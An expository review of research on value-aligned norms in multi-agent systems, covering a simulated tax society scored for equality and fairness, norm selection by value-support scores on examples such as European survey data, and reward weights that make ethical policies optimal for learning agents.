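Group 1 always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 members have paid every tax they owed. These honest agents are trapped along with the evaders. The norms score 0.93 for fairness, but Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the norms impoverish many law-abiding agents, most of whom finish in the lower half of the original wealth range.

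The norms for both values together keep money from flowing into or out of the poorest group, as the fairness norms do, but their payouts to the other groups look more like those of the equality norms. They also rely on a larger fine. Montes and Sierra suggest that this is because a fine hurts only evaders, and harm to everyone else did not matter in the search for fairness alone.

### How much each norm contributes

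A high score for the whole set does not show which norms earned it. Montes and Sierra answer this with the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team that they take from cooperative game theory. (Here "value" means a quantity of credit and has nothing to do with values such as equality.) Imagine adding the four norms to an unregulated society one at a time and recording how much the alignment score changes when each arrives. The change depends on which norms are already there, so one repeats this for all 24 possible orders. A norm's Shapley value is its average contribution:

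*φ*(*n*) = sum over *S* of [|*S*|! (3 − |*S*|)! / 4!] × [*Algn*(*S* with *n*) − *Algn*(*S*)],

where *S* is any collection of the other three norms and |*S*| is how many it contains.

For example, suppose there were only a detection norm and a fine norm. Detection alone raises the score by 0.2, because caught evaders must at least pay their tax. A fine alone does nothing, because the authority never catches anyone. The two together raise the score by 0.6. Detection contributes 0.2 if it is added first and 0.6 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The fine contributes 0 if it is added first and 0.4 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to the joint increase of 0.6.

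To remove a norm from the tax society, Montes and Sierra reset its numbers to their values in a baseline where nobody's wealth changes: no tax, no detection, no fine, and equal shares of an empty fund. They prove that the four norms' contributions always add up to the full set's score minus the baseline's, which can be checked against their results.

| | Equality | Fairness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
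| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum of contributions | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Score of the baseline | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Baseline plus contributions | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

For equality, the contributions sum to 0.61. Adding them to the theoretical starting score of 0.33 gives 0.94, and adding them to the simulated baseline of 0.34 gives the reported 0.95. The fairness figures also add up. For the two values together, the total is 0.61 instead of the reported 0.66, and Montes and Sierra elsewhere give the sum of the contributions as 0.88, which does not match their list.

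Multiplying the average equality score under these norms (0.71) by the average fairness score (0.88) gives 0.62, which is also below 0.66. This is not conclusive, because an average of products need not equal the product of the averages. But a search that keeps the highest of many noisy estimates will tend to keep a set of norms whose 500 runs happened to go well. Scoring the chosen norms again on fresh runs would show whether this happened, and would be a sensible precaution before reporting the score to the public.

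### Where equality comes from

Montes and Sierra attribute nearly all the equality to the collection norm and almost none to the redistribution norm. They conclude that the wealth distribution shrinks when the society collects taxes, before it pays anything back. This is hard to reconcile with the Gini index, which measures gaps relative to the mean. If agents with 25 and 75 each pay 20 per cent, they have 20 and 60, and the index is still 0.25. When each then receives 10, they have 30 and 70, and the index falls to 0.20.

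The same holds for the norms the search found. The five groups start with average wealths of about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives a Gini index of 0.32 between groups. If everyone paid, the first collection would lower it only to 0.31, and the payout would then lower it to 0.21.

The redistribution norm has a Shapley value of only 0.03 because the baseline also redistributes money. Resetting the norm replaces the chosen shares with equal ones, and the chosen shares were already nearly equal, so the 0.03 measures the effect of small departures from equal shares. The fairness norms depart much further from equal shares, and there redistribution contributes 0.45. A Shapley value therefore measures how much a norm matters compared with a particular alternative, and a policy-maker who stopped paying the money back because of the 0.03 would be making a serious mistake.

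A norm can matter even if its contribution is zero. For the two values together, the collection norm scores 0.00 even though it taxes four of the five groups at more than half their wealth. Montes and Sierra show that a norm with a zero contribution is sure to be irrelevant only if adding a norm to a combination never lowers the score. They checked all the combinations and found that this holds for the equality norms but not for the other two sets. The collection norm may therefore help in some combinations and do harm in others. For instance, taxing honest agents while no one looks for evaders makes the evaders richer by comparison.

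### Whether the two values are compatible

Montes and Sierra call a group of values compatible to degree *d* under a set of norms if those norms score at least *d* on every value in the group. The degree is therefore the lowest of the separate scores. Compatibility depends on the norms, so equality and fairness may be compatible under one tax code but not under another.

| Norms chosen for | Equality | Fairness | Both (product) | Degree of compatibility |
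|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Both (product) | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Greatest compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Norms chosen for fairness also improve equality a good deal, even though the fairness formula does not refer to the spread of wealth. Norms chosen for equality, however, score below zero on fairness, and Montes and Sierra describe them as very neglectful of it. Yet those norms raise the fairness score to −0.28, from −0.59 with no regulation. Whether they harm fairness or improve it too little therefore depends on whether the baseline is zero or the unregulated society.

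The last row comes from another search, which maximised the lower of the two scores. It found tax rates of 4, 60, 74, 33 and 58 per cent, shares of 3, 37, 35, 16 and 9 per cent, a detection rate of 45 per cent and a fine of 85 per cent. These norms punish evaders more harshly than the norms for both values do, yet they score lower on fairness. Montes and Sierra admit that compatibility improves little, from 0.71 to 0.74.

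In the plotted run, the resulting society divides into two classes, one with less than 50 units of wealth and one with more, and all the evaders are in the lower class. Wealth varies little enough within each class to keep the Gini index low. By these two formulas, then, the best compromise between equality and fairness is a society whose lower class contains every evader and many people who did nothing wrong. The designers might well reject such a society when they see it, and Montes and Sierra intend their measures to lead designers to reconsider in this way before anyone adopts the norms.

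Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, search for norms that serve several values at once in an adapted version of the same society. Their program keeps each set of norms unless another set does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The simulated citizens then vote on which of the remaining sets to adopt. The winning set scored 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, both above 0.74. But its catch rate for evaders is 92 per cent, even though the model's description has the same cap of one half, and its printed redistribution shares add up to 276 per cent. The number of evaders also varies, so the scores are not directly comparable.

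Riad and colleagues also ran a version with five values, in which the poorest group's only value is to pay a low tax rate. The winning solution taxes that group at 71 per cent, the highest rate of all. Each citizen picks at random which norm to care about before voting, so the poor can't reliably use the vote to defend their assigned value.

### The final state or the road to it

The alignment score of the tax society depends only on the state after ten rounds. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, had proposed a definition that looks at every step on the way. It starts from a preference, *Prf*(*s*, *s*′), which states on a scale from −1 to 1 how much an agent prefers a new state *s*′ to the old state *s* with respect to some value. The alignment score is the average preference over all the steps of all the sampled runs:

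*Algn* = (sum of *Prf*(*s*, *s*′) over every step of every run) / (*x* × *l*),

where *x* is the number of runs and *l* the number of steps in each. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) also works with paths through the states of a world. In Sierra and colleagues' definition the preferences belong to individual agents, so two agents can disagree about how well the same norm serves equality, and a score for the whole society requires some way of combining their views.

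Montes and Sierra explain in their 2021 paper that they changed both features because they take the position of an outside examiner, such as a tax authority, which can see everyone's wealth and has a target for where society should end up. Such an examiner judges only how good things eventually are, regardless of how society got there.

The change often makes no difference. Suppose the preference is the rise in a state's score, *f*(*s*′) − *f*(*s*). Over a run, every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is the final score minus the initial one. If all runs have the same length and begin alike, both definitions rank norms the same way. They can disagree only when the preference depends on more than the rise in score.

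One of Sierra and colleagues' own formulas for equality does. It describes an agent who likes equal states, but only if its own gain is not lower:

*Prf* = (1 − |*y*′ − *x*′| / max(*x*′, *y*′)) × (*x*′ − *x*) / max(*x*′, *x*),

where *x* and *x*′ are the agent's own wealth before and after the step, and *y*′ is the other agent's wealth afterwards. Now take two people, Ana and Ben, who have 10 coins each. Under the "steady" norms, a fund pays each of them 5 coins in each of two rounds. Under the "turns" norms, it pays Ana 10 coins in the first round and Ben 10 in the second. Either way, both end with 20.

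| Norms | Wealth of Ana and Ben | Final equality score (1 − 2*G*) | Ana's average preference | Ben's average preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | (10, 10), (15, 15), (20, 20) | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Turns | (10, 10), (20, 10), (20, 20) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Under the steady norms, Ana's first step scores 1 × 5/15 = 0.33 and her second 1 × 5/20 = 0.25, for an average of 0.29. Under the turns norms, her first step scores 0.5 × 10/20 = 0.25. The 0.5 is there because Ben has half as much as she does. Her second step scores 0 because she gains nothing, so her average is 0.125. Both Ana and Ben do better under the steady norms when judged by the steps, although the two sets of norms are equally good when judged by the final state.

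The steps matter if Ben needs the money in the first round to pay his rent. But the path-based score also depends on things that have little to do with equality. The formula gives higher scores to gains that come in small portions. If the fund paid both of them all 10 coins in the first round, each would average only 0.25, less than under the steady norms, even though they would never be unequal.

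Montes and Sierra also mention applying the value function to every state that a run visits and taking the average or the minimum. With the minimum, the steady norms score 1 and the turns norms score 0.67, which is the equality score when Ana has 20 and Ben has 10. Paying everything at once also scores 1. This version seems to suit a value that people want respected at all times, while a score for the final state is enough for a long-term target. Sierra and colleagues suggest other methods, such as giving more weight to the distant future or favouring steady improvement over fluctuation. A published alignment score is hard to interpret unless the designers also say which method they used.

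### If agents could choose whether to pay

Agents in the tax society make no decisions, so evaders evade whatever the punishment and the others pay whatever the tax. Montes and Sierra adopted this simplification to focus on the search for norms, and they stress that their method also works with agents who reason. They expect the best norms to change with the make-up of the society. The number of evaders, ten, is arbitrary. With more than 40, the fairness formula would need revision because the poorest group could no longer include them all.

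The reported norms suggest how large the change might be. Consider an agent that cares only about its expected wealth in the current round and can choose whether to pay. Under the norms for both values, agents in groups 2 to 5 lose between 56 and 79 per cent of their wealth if they pay. If they evade, the authority catches them 31 per cent of the time, and they can lose at most all their wealth, so their expected loss is at most 31 per cent. Evasion therefore leaves four-fifths of the population better off on average. Under the fairness norms, it does so for the two richest groups. An agent that looked further ahead might hesitate, since ruin would leave it stuck in group 1. Still, norms that work well on 190 agents who cannot evade may lead many of them to evade once they can.

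Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, address this weakness. They also search for norms by an evolutionary process, but they look for norms that rational agents would choose to follow, and they test the method on simulated traffic. They aim for coordination, whereas Montes and Sierra aim for moral values. An operator of a system with opaque agents would presumably want both. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, turn to agents that themselves reason with values, and criticise earlier approaches for treating values as mere labels on actions or states.

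### Who decides what fairness means

The designers alone decide what each value means. Montes and Sierra count this as an advantage, because it gives the designer complete control and spares the agents from interpreting abstract words. Equality may concern wealth in a tax code and chores in a household. But no one in the simulated society can object that fairness should also protect honest people from poverty, and the search will exploit whatever the formula leaves out.

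In a small experiment by Sierra and colleagues, the norm that best serves equality depends on how equality is defined. Two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. They play under three norms: no tax on winnings, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax, which takes a larger share of larger winnings. If equality means a small gap relative to the richer player's total, the progressive tax is best whenever one player always makes the same move and the other chooses at random. The flat tax does no better than no tax, since it leaves the relative gap unchanged. If equality counts only when one's own gain does not suffer, the three norms usually tie. A player who always cooperates and prefers personal gain regardless of equality ranks no tax first and the progressive tax last.

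We would have more reason to think the formulas represent a society's members if the members were asked what they value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explores how to learn these values from people's preferences. Even a correct formula would need revision. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) point out that a match between a system's norms and its members' values does not last, because members come and go and their values change.

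The tax search also starts with four fixed norms and adjusts only the numbers in them. Often, though, a legislator must choose which regulations to adopt from a list of candidates. One way to choose is to judge each regulation by the actions it requires or forbids, without simulating the consequences of those actions.

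## Choosing regulations by the values they support

Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, propose a method for choosing norms by the values they support when some of the candidates contradict or repeat one another. The policy-maker supplies the candidate norms, a ranking of values, and a judgment of how good or bad each action is according to each value. A program then finds the consistent set of norms that best supports the values.

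*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method with public consultations in mind. By November 2017, 11 consultations on the French website Parlement et Citoyens had produced 1,411 proposed articles of law, too many for any official to compare all the possible combinations by hand.

### Praise and blame

In the 2018 version, the policy-maker states directly how far each norm supports each value, on a scale from −1 to 1. The 2023 version calculates this number from judgments about actions. It takes from moral philosophy the idea that actions connect norms to values, since norms regulate actions and values are standards for judging them. If an action is good by some value, a norm that requires or permits the action supports that value, and a norm that forbids it works against that value.

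Each value has two functions. *α*⁺(*a*) scores how praiseworthy it is to perform action *a*, and *α*⁻(*a*) scores how praiseworthy it is to skip it. Both range from −1 (entirely blameworthy) to 1. In the 2023 paper's example game, agents walking from one place to another may find rubbish in their way, which they can kick aside or carry to a bin. For the value of civility, clearing the rubbish scores 0.8, but leaving it scores 0 rather than −0.8, because the rubbish is not the agent's own. The only restriction is that *α*⁺(*a*) × *α*⁻(*a*) ≤ 0, so performing and skipping an action cannot both be praiseworthy.

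The degree to which norm *n* supports value *v* is then

- *π*(*v*, *n*) = (*α*⁺(*a*) − *α*⁻(*a*)) / 2 if *n* obliges agents to do *a*,
- *π*(*v*, *n*) = *ε* × (*α*⁺(*a*) − *α*⁻(*a*)) / 2 if *n* permits *a*,
- *π*(*v*, *n*) = −(*α*⁺(*a*) − *α*⁻(*a*)) / 2 if *n* forbids *a*.

The policy-maker chooses *ε* between 0 and 1. At 0, permissions count for nothing, and at 1 they count as much as obligations.

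An obligation to clear the rubbish therefore supports civility to degree (0.8 − 0) / 2 = 0.4. The formula would also give 0.4 to an obligation to repay a debt, if repaying earns no praise (0) and failing to repay is blameworthy (−0.8). Many people would see a large difference between the two obligations, since it seems fair to force people to pay what they owe but not to force them to be generous. Serramia and colleagues present this formula as one option and allow any other that meets their conditions, one of which is that a norm about a morally neutral action must score zero.

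### From a ranking to a score

The policy-maker only has to rank the values, and the method turns the ranking into weights. The lowest value has weight 1, and every other value has a weight of 1 plus the weights of all the values below it. Three values in strict order therefore have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so each value outweighs all the lower ones together. The score of a set of norms *N* is

*va*(*N*) = sum of *π*(*v*, *n*) × *r*(*v*) over every norm *n* in *N* and every value *v*,

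where *r*(*v*) is the weight of value *v*. Serramia and colleagues call this the value alignment score. It differs from the alignment score of the tax society, which is an average over simulated outcomes, so "support score" is a safer name for it.

The rubbish game has two values, civility and timeliness, and three candidate norms. Serramia and colleagues rank civility first and set *ε* to 1. The last column shows the scores with the ranking reversed.

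| Norm | Support for civility | Support for timeliness | Score, civility first | Score, timeliness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblige agents to clear rubbish in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Oblige agents to clear all rubbish they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Permit agents to kick rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The policy-maker can enact only one of these norms, because the permission to kick rubbish aside conflicts with both obligations, and the obligation to clear all visible rubbish makes the obligation to clear rubbish in one's way redundant. If civility ranks first, the method selects the narrower obligation, which scores 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. The broader obligation does more for civility but takes too much time. If timeliness ranks first, the method would select the permission.

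### Finding the best consistent set

With more norms, the program has to search for the best set. It gives each norm *i* a variable *x*ᵢ, which is 1 if the policy-maker should enact the norm and 0 if not, and maximises

sum of *x*ᵢ × *va*({*n*ᵢ}),

subject to *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair of norms that conflict, and for every pair in which one norm is a more general version of the other. This is a binary integer program, a standard type of problem for which good commercial software exists.

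Suppose a town cares about quiet and trade and has three candidate norms. The first permits night deliveries to shops, the second forbids them, and the third obliges drivers to switch off their engines while unloading. Only the first two conflict. For quiet, making a night delivery scores −0.6 and skipping it scores 0.6. For trade, the scores are 0.8 and −0.8. Switching off the engine scores 0.8 for quiet, and leaving it on scores −0.4. For trade, these score −0.1 and 0.1, because switching off takes a little time. With *ε* = 1, the results are as follows.

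| Norm | Support for quiet | Support for trade | Score, quiet first | Score, trade first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit night deliveries | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Forbid night deliveries | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| Oblige drivers to switch off engines | 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

If quiet ranks first, the best set is the ban and the engine rule, with a score of 1.5. If trade ranks first, the permission replaces the ban, the engine rule stays, and the best set scores 1.4.

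The choice depends on the scores as well as the ranking. If residents minded night deliveries less, so that the two scores for quiet were −0.35 and 0.35, permitting them would score 2 × (−0.35) + 0.8 = 0.1. The town would then allow night deliveries even though it ranks quiet above trade.

Serramia and colleagues prove that their 2018 version of the search, which also takes account of a budget and the cost of each norm, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The search was still manageable in their tests on 27,000 generated problems. The hardest kind took about 1.6 seconds with 500 norms and 280 seconds with 5,000 on an ordinary computer. Conflicts between norms slowed the search, while overlaps sped it up because choosing a general norm rules out all its narrower versions at once. A policy-maker will probably find it much harder to supply good judgments than to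 compute the answer.

### Adoption and divorce in three countries

In the main example of their 2023 paper, Serramia and colleagues take their judgments from Swedish, Albanian and Czech answers to the 2017 European Values Study. They ask whether each country should permit or forbid divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. The two values are religion and permissiveness.

Serramia and colleagues count respondents as religious if they called religion important in their lives. The weight of religion is the share of religious respondents, and the weight of permissiveness is the share of the rest. The judgment of an action under each value is the average answer of the corresponding group. The survey question on adoption was whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and the one on divorce was how far divorce can be justified. They convert the answers to a scale from −1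 to 1 and assume that the score for skipping an action is the opposite of the score for performing it.

| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of religion | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Weight of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Adoption, judged by religion | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| Adoption, judged by permissiveness | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| Divorce, judged by religion | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
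| Divorce, judged by permissiveness | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| Score for permitting adoption | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.07 |
| Score for permitting divorce | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.25 |

Forbidding an action gets the opposite score from permitting it, so the method recommends that Sweden and the Czech Republic permit both actions and that Albania forbid both.

Serramia and colleagues conclude that choosing regulations requires knowing how a society interprets values as well as how it ranks them. Sweden and the Czech Republic rank religion and permissiveness the same way, but religious Swedes approve of adoption, while religious Czechs on average slightly disapprove. Religious Swedes even view adoption and divorce more favourably than permissive Albanians do. Swapping the weights of the two values would not change the outcome in Sweden or Albania, where both values lead to the same decisions. In the Czech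 Republic, it would lower the score for permitting adoption to −0.04, so the method would forbid adoption but still permit divorce.

They also suggest that a program could explain why it rejected a norm by stating what would have to change for the norm to be selected. For example, a Czech ban on adoption would be selected only if the weight of religion rose from 22 to more than 57 per cent.

But the values contribute less to this example than they seem to. The weights are the sizes of two groups, and the judgments are the average answers of the same two groups. Multiplying each group's weight by its judgment and adding the results gives the average answer of all respondents, apart from small differences because some people skipped a question. A policy-maker could get the same recommendations by averaging the survey answers, without mentioning religion or permissiveness. Serramia and colleagues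 offer the example as a proof of concept. It shows how the calculation works, but it is not evidence that reasoning through values leads to better laws.

The step from survey answers to laws is also doubtful. The Albanian scores for divorce correspond to average answers of about 4.0 and 4.7 on a scale from 1 (never justified) to 10 (always justified). The method turns this mild disapproval into a ban, although people can think divorce is seldom justified without wanting the law to forbid it. The candidate norm also concerns only justified divorces, so Albania would forbid even those. A ban on adoption would affect a minority whose answers hardly change the national average. Norms that are "value-aligned" in this sense fit a society's prevailing judgments, which may be unjust.

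### Many small benefits against one large one

*A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), by three of the same researchers, had criticised adding up scores. Its example is an airport border. One norm lets everyone cross freely, which supports free movement. Six others support safety: they require travellers to show an identity card, show a passport, pass a security check or fill in a customs form, and two of them are narrower versions of the form rule. Free crossing conflicts with all six. Suppose society prefers free movement, giving it weight 2 and safety weight 1. Free crossing then scores 2, but the passport rule, the security check and the form together score 3. The program would therefore impose the checks, even though society ranks free movement above safety.

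*Value-aligned AI*, by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, calls norms of this kind "mediocre". These norms do not support the most important value, but their small scores can add up to more than the score of a norm that does. This is a problem only if they conflict with the better norm or the budget cannot cover them all, since otherwise the program can enact every one.

The 2020 method avoids the problem by using only the order of the values. It first ranks norms that support higher values above norms that support lower ones. It then orders sets of norms much as a dictionary orders words. It prefers the set with more norms from the top class, and considers the next class only if there is a tie. At the airport, this is equivalent to giving free crossing a weight of 7 and each safety norm a weight of 1, so even all six safety norms together could not outweigh it. The policy-maker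 has to say only whether a norm supports a value, which is easier than saying how much. For the town with the night deliveries, this method would choose the same sets as before under both rankings.

But it has the opposite weakness, because a norm that barely supports free movement would be chosen over any number of norms that make travellers much safer. The 2020 version also cannot record that a norm harms a value, although doing so sometimes solves the original problem. If free crossing fully harms safety and each check fully harms free movement, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and each check scores 1 − 2 = −1, so adding the scores gives the right answer.

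The 2018 paper records such harms in its own version of the airport, but its printed solution combines free crossing with a form for either locals or visitors. By the paper's formula, that combination scores zero, less than free crossing alone, so the solution is correct only if one ignores the harms. This combination is allowed only because the list of conflicts omits the one between free crossing and the narrower form rules. A program that selects norms relies entirely on such lists, and an official could easily overlook a missing entry among a thousand proposals.

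The 2023 method goes back to adding up numbers for how good each norm is for each value. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that adding makes the method "inherently utilitarian" and that it may not be possible to assign such numbers.

### What a norm requires and what it brings about

Montes and Sierra, who designed the tax society, describe the 2018 approach as "somewhat opposite of ours", because it selects from a list of finished norms while they search for the best numbers to use in a fixed set of norms. More importantly, the methods differ in how they establish that a norm supports a value. Serramia and colleagues get this from the policy-maker, either directly or through judgments of actions. Montes and Sierra take what they call a consequentialist view of values and measure the results of the norms in a simulation. Sierra and colleagues had already stated the underlying assumption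 that a value's worth is determined by the outcomes of the actions aligned with it.

Measuring outcomes can reveal side effects that nobody would see by reading the rules, such as the rich evaders under the tax norms chosen for equality. Norms can also depend on one another. The fine for evasion depends on detection, but a method that adds up the scores of separate norms gives the fine the same score whether or not evaders are caught. The support score also doesn't depend on whether anyone obeys. The ban on night deliveries scores 0.4 even if every driver ignores it, or if it sends the same vans past a school at eight in the morning.

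Outcome measures, however, are only as good as the simulation, and for most regulations no realistic simulation exists. It is hard to imagine one that could predict the effects of an adoption law. Some values also seem to concern the action itself rather than its outcome. The 2018 paper mentions a norm to wear dark clothes at a funeral, which promotes respect. A mourner shows respect by following the norm, and there may be no later state of the world in which that respect could be measured.

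People who judge actions often think about consequences, which makes the contrast less sharp. In the rubbish game, kicking rubbish aside is blameworthy because the rubbish could spill, block someone's path or hurt someone. The policy-maker makes these predictions informally, and the method never checks them. *Value-aligned AI* denies that the additive method is a strict application of consequentialism, because the method calculates scores from the support that norms give to values instead of from the norms' consequences. The calculation does work this way, but the judgments that go into it can depend on expected consequences.

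The two methods also differ in how people can discover mistakes. A simulation produces a society that the designers can inspect. The selection method produces only a list of norms and a score, so a wrong judgment entered as a number can affect the recommendation without being noticed. However, a resident can dispute the claim that clearing rubbish deserves 0.8 without understanding a computer model, while few residents could check a simulation of 200 taxpayers.

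If a simulation is available, a city could use both methods, first selecting a few consistent sets of regulations by their support score and then simulating each set to look for side effects. The support score alone shows only that the rules require conduct the society approves of. Whether the agents will behave that way depends partly on what they gain from it. The rubbish game comes from research on agents that learn from rewards, in which a designer can try to make the right action the most rewarding one.

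## Rewards for learning agents: making the ethical choice the best choice

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. Over thousands of attempts, it learns which actions lead to high rewards. A designer can therefore shape the agent's behaviour by changing the rewards, without programming the behaviour directly. Unlike the taxpayers in the simulated society, who paid or evaded tax regardless of the size of the fine, a learning agent changes its behaviour in response to fines.

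Researchers call a rule that fixes the agent's action in every state a policy, which here has nothing to do with public policy. The return of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less:

return = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the expected reward at step *t*, and the discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 0.7, a reward of 10 that arrives four steps from now counts as 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.4. The optimal policy is the one with the highest return.

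### How large the ethical reward must be

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, start with an agent that already has a goal of its own and add an ethical reward. The ethical reward has a normative part, which is negative when the agent breaks a norm, and an evaluative part, which is positive when it does something praiseworthy. The agent then learns from the combined reward

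*R* = *R*₀ + *w* × (*R*ₙ + *R*ₑ),

where *R*₀ is its own reward, *R*ₙ the normative part, *R*ₑ the evaluative part and *w* the ethical weight.

Suppose an agent earns 10 units of its own reward if it ignores someone in need and 7 if it stops to help, and helping also earns 2 units of ethical reward. If the ethical reward is multiplied by a weight *w*, helping is worth 7 + 2*w* in total, so it is the better choice only if *w* exceeds 1.5. Helping is worth 9 with a weight of 1, so the agent ignores the person, and 11 with a weight of 2, so it helps. At exactly 1.5 the two choices are equally good, and the agent may learn either.

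With more policies to choose from, the designer needs a weight that beats every unethical one. Let *π* be the best ethical policy, and write *V*₀ for a policy's return in own reward and *V*ₑₜₕ for its return in ethical reward. The weight must satisfy

*w* > (*V*₀(*ρ*) − *V*₀(*π*)) / (*V*ₑₜₕ(*π*) − *V*ₑₜₕ(*ρ*))

for every unethical policy *ρ*. The numerator is what the agent gives up by being ethical, and the denominator is what it gains in ethical reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists, on certain conditions. Their argument is short. If an unethical policy is optimal under some weight, a larger weight will make it worse than the ethical one. A finite environment has only finitely many policies that need checking, so the designer can take the largest weight that any of them requires and go slightly above it. Every optimal policy is then ethical,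 and it also earns as much own reward as an ethical policy can.

In the water example, the weights expressed how important each value was, and a high score on one value could make up for a low score on another. Here the weight has to be large enough to rule out such compensation. A weighted sum works well for this but is poor at finding compromises. Suppose one policy earns 10 units of the agent's own reward and 0 of ethical reward, a second earns 4 of each, and a third earns 0 of its own reward and 10 of ethical reward. No weight makes the second policy optimal, because one of the two extremes always has a higher weighted sum. The ethical policy is an extreme, so a large enough weight can always make it optimal.

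The theorem also requires that an ethical policy exist. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare this condition to the principle that "ought" implies "can", but the condition is stronger, because a policy counts as ethical only if it achieves the best possible scores for both obeying norms and performing praiseworthy acts. If a car earns praise for saving a child and a penalty for crossing a solid white line to do so, no policy achieves both, and the theorem does not apply until the designer writes an exception into the norm.

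The definition also sets no limit on what the agent must sacrifice. Praiseworthy acts include good deeds that nobody has a duty to do, but the method raises the weight until the agent's best policy includes as many of them as possible.

### The public civility game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the method with a version of the rubbish game from the previous section. Two agents cross a small grid to their destinations, and rubbish blocks the left agent's path. Only the left agent learns, while the other follows a fixed routine. The learner receives a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives and 20 on arrival. For civility, it receives 10 for pushing the rubbish into a bin and −10 for throwing it at the other agent.

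The algorithm first finds the policies that are optimal for at least one weight. It picks out the ethical one and calculates when that policy beats the rest. Three policies remain in this game:

| Policy | Own return | Normative return | Evaluative return | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Get rid of it without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
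| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

Compared with the second policy, using the bin loses 2.27 − 0.59 = 1.68 and gains 2.4, so the weight must exceed 1.68 / 2.4 = 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call the second policy "regimented", although the agent can still throw the rubbish at someone and would just receive less reward for it. They suggest a weight of 0.71. An agent they trained in the resulting environment with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action in each state, learned to use the bin.

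The threshold depends on how much the agent discounts future rewards. The returns in the table fit a discount factor *γ* of 0.7 and journeys that reach the goal after three, four and five steps. For these journeys, the weight has to exceed 2.1 − 2*γ*. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would need a weight above 1.1. With a weight of 0.71, its best policy would be to spare the other agent but not to use the bin. The designer therefore has to know the agent's discount factor as well as what it is rewarded for.

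### Two agents and a box of apples

With several learners, one agent's best policy may depend on what the others do. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) therefore look for dominant policies, which are at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do. They assume that each agent has a policy that earns the most ethical reward regardless of the others and, among the policies that do so, earns the most individual reward. They prove that some weight on the ethical reward then makes this policy dominant for every agent.

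To calculate the weight, they solve the problem for one agent at a time, holding the other agents' behaviour fixed, and use the largest result for every agent. Giving each agent its own weight would also work, but they consider it unfair to give some agents larger incentives to be good than others. Unlike the theorem, the calculation also requires that a weight large enough to make ethical conduct the best reply to ethical agents is still large enough when the others behave badly. They have in mind goals that some of the agents can achieve on behalf of all, as when one passer-by rescues a drowning child.

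Their test is a game in which two agents gather apples on a grid of 12 cells. Apples grow in three of the cells, and an empty one has a 5 per cent chance of producing a new apple at each step. Each agent needs ten apples to survive. If both reach an apple at the same time, the more efficient agent gets it. Either agent can also take apples from a donation box.

An agent's own reward is 1 for each apple it gathers, −1 for each apple it donates, and −1 for each step when it has fewer than ten. The ethical reward, which represents beneficence, is 0.7 for donating when the agent has more than ten apples and the box has room, and −1 for taking from the box when the agent already has enough. With a box that holds five apples, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 on the ethical reward and the other needed 1.6, so both received 2.6. The weights were 2.2 for a box that holds one apple and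 1.9 for a box that holds 15.

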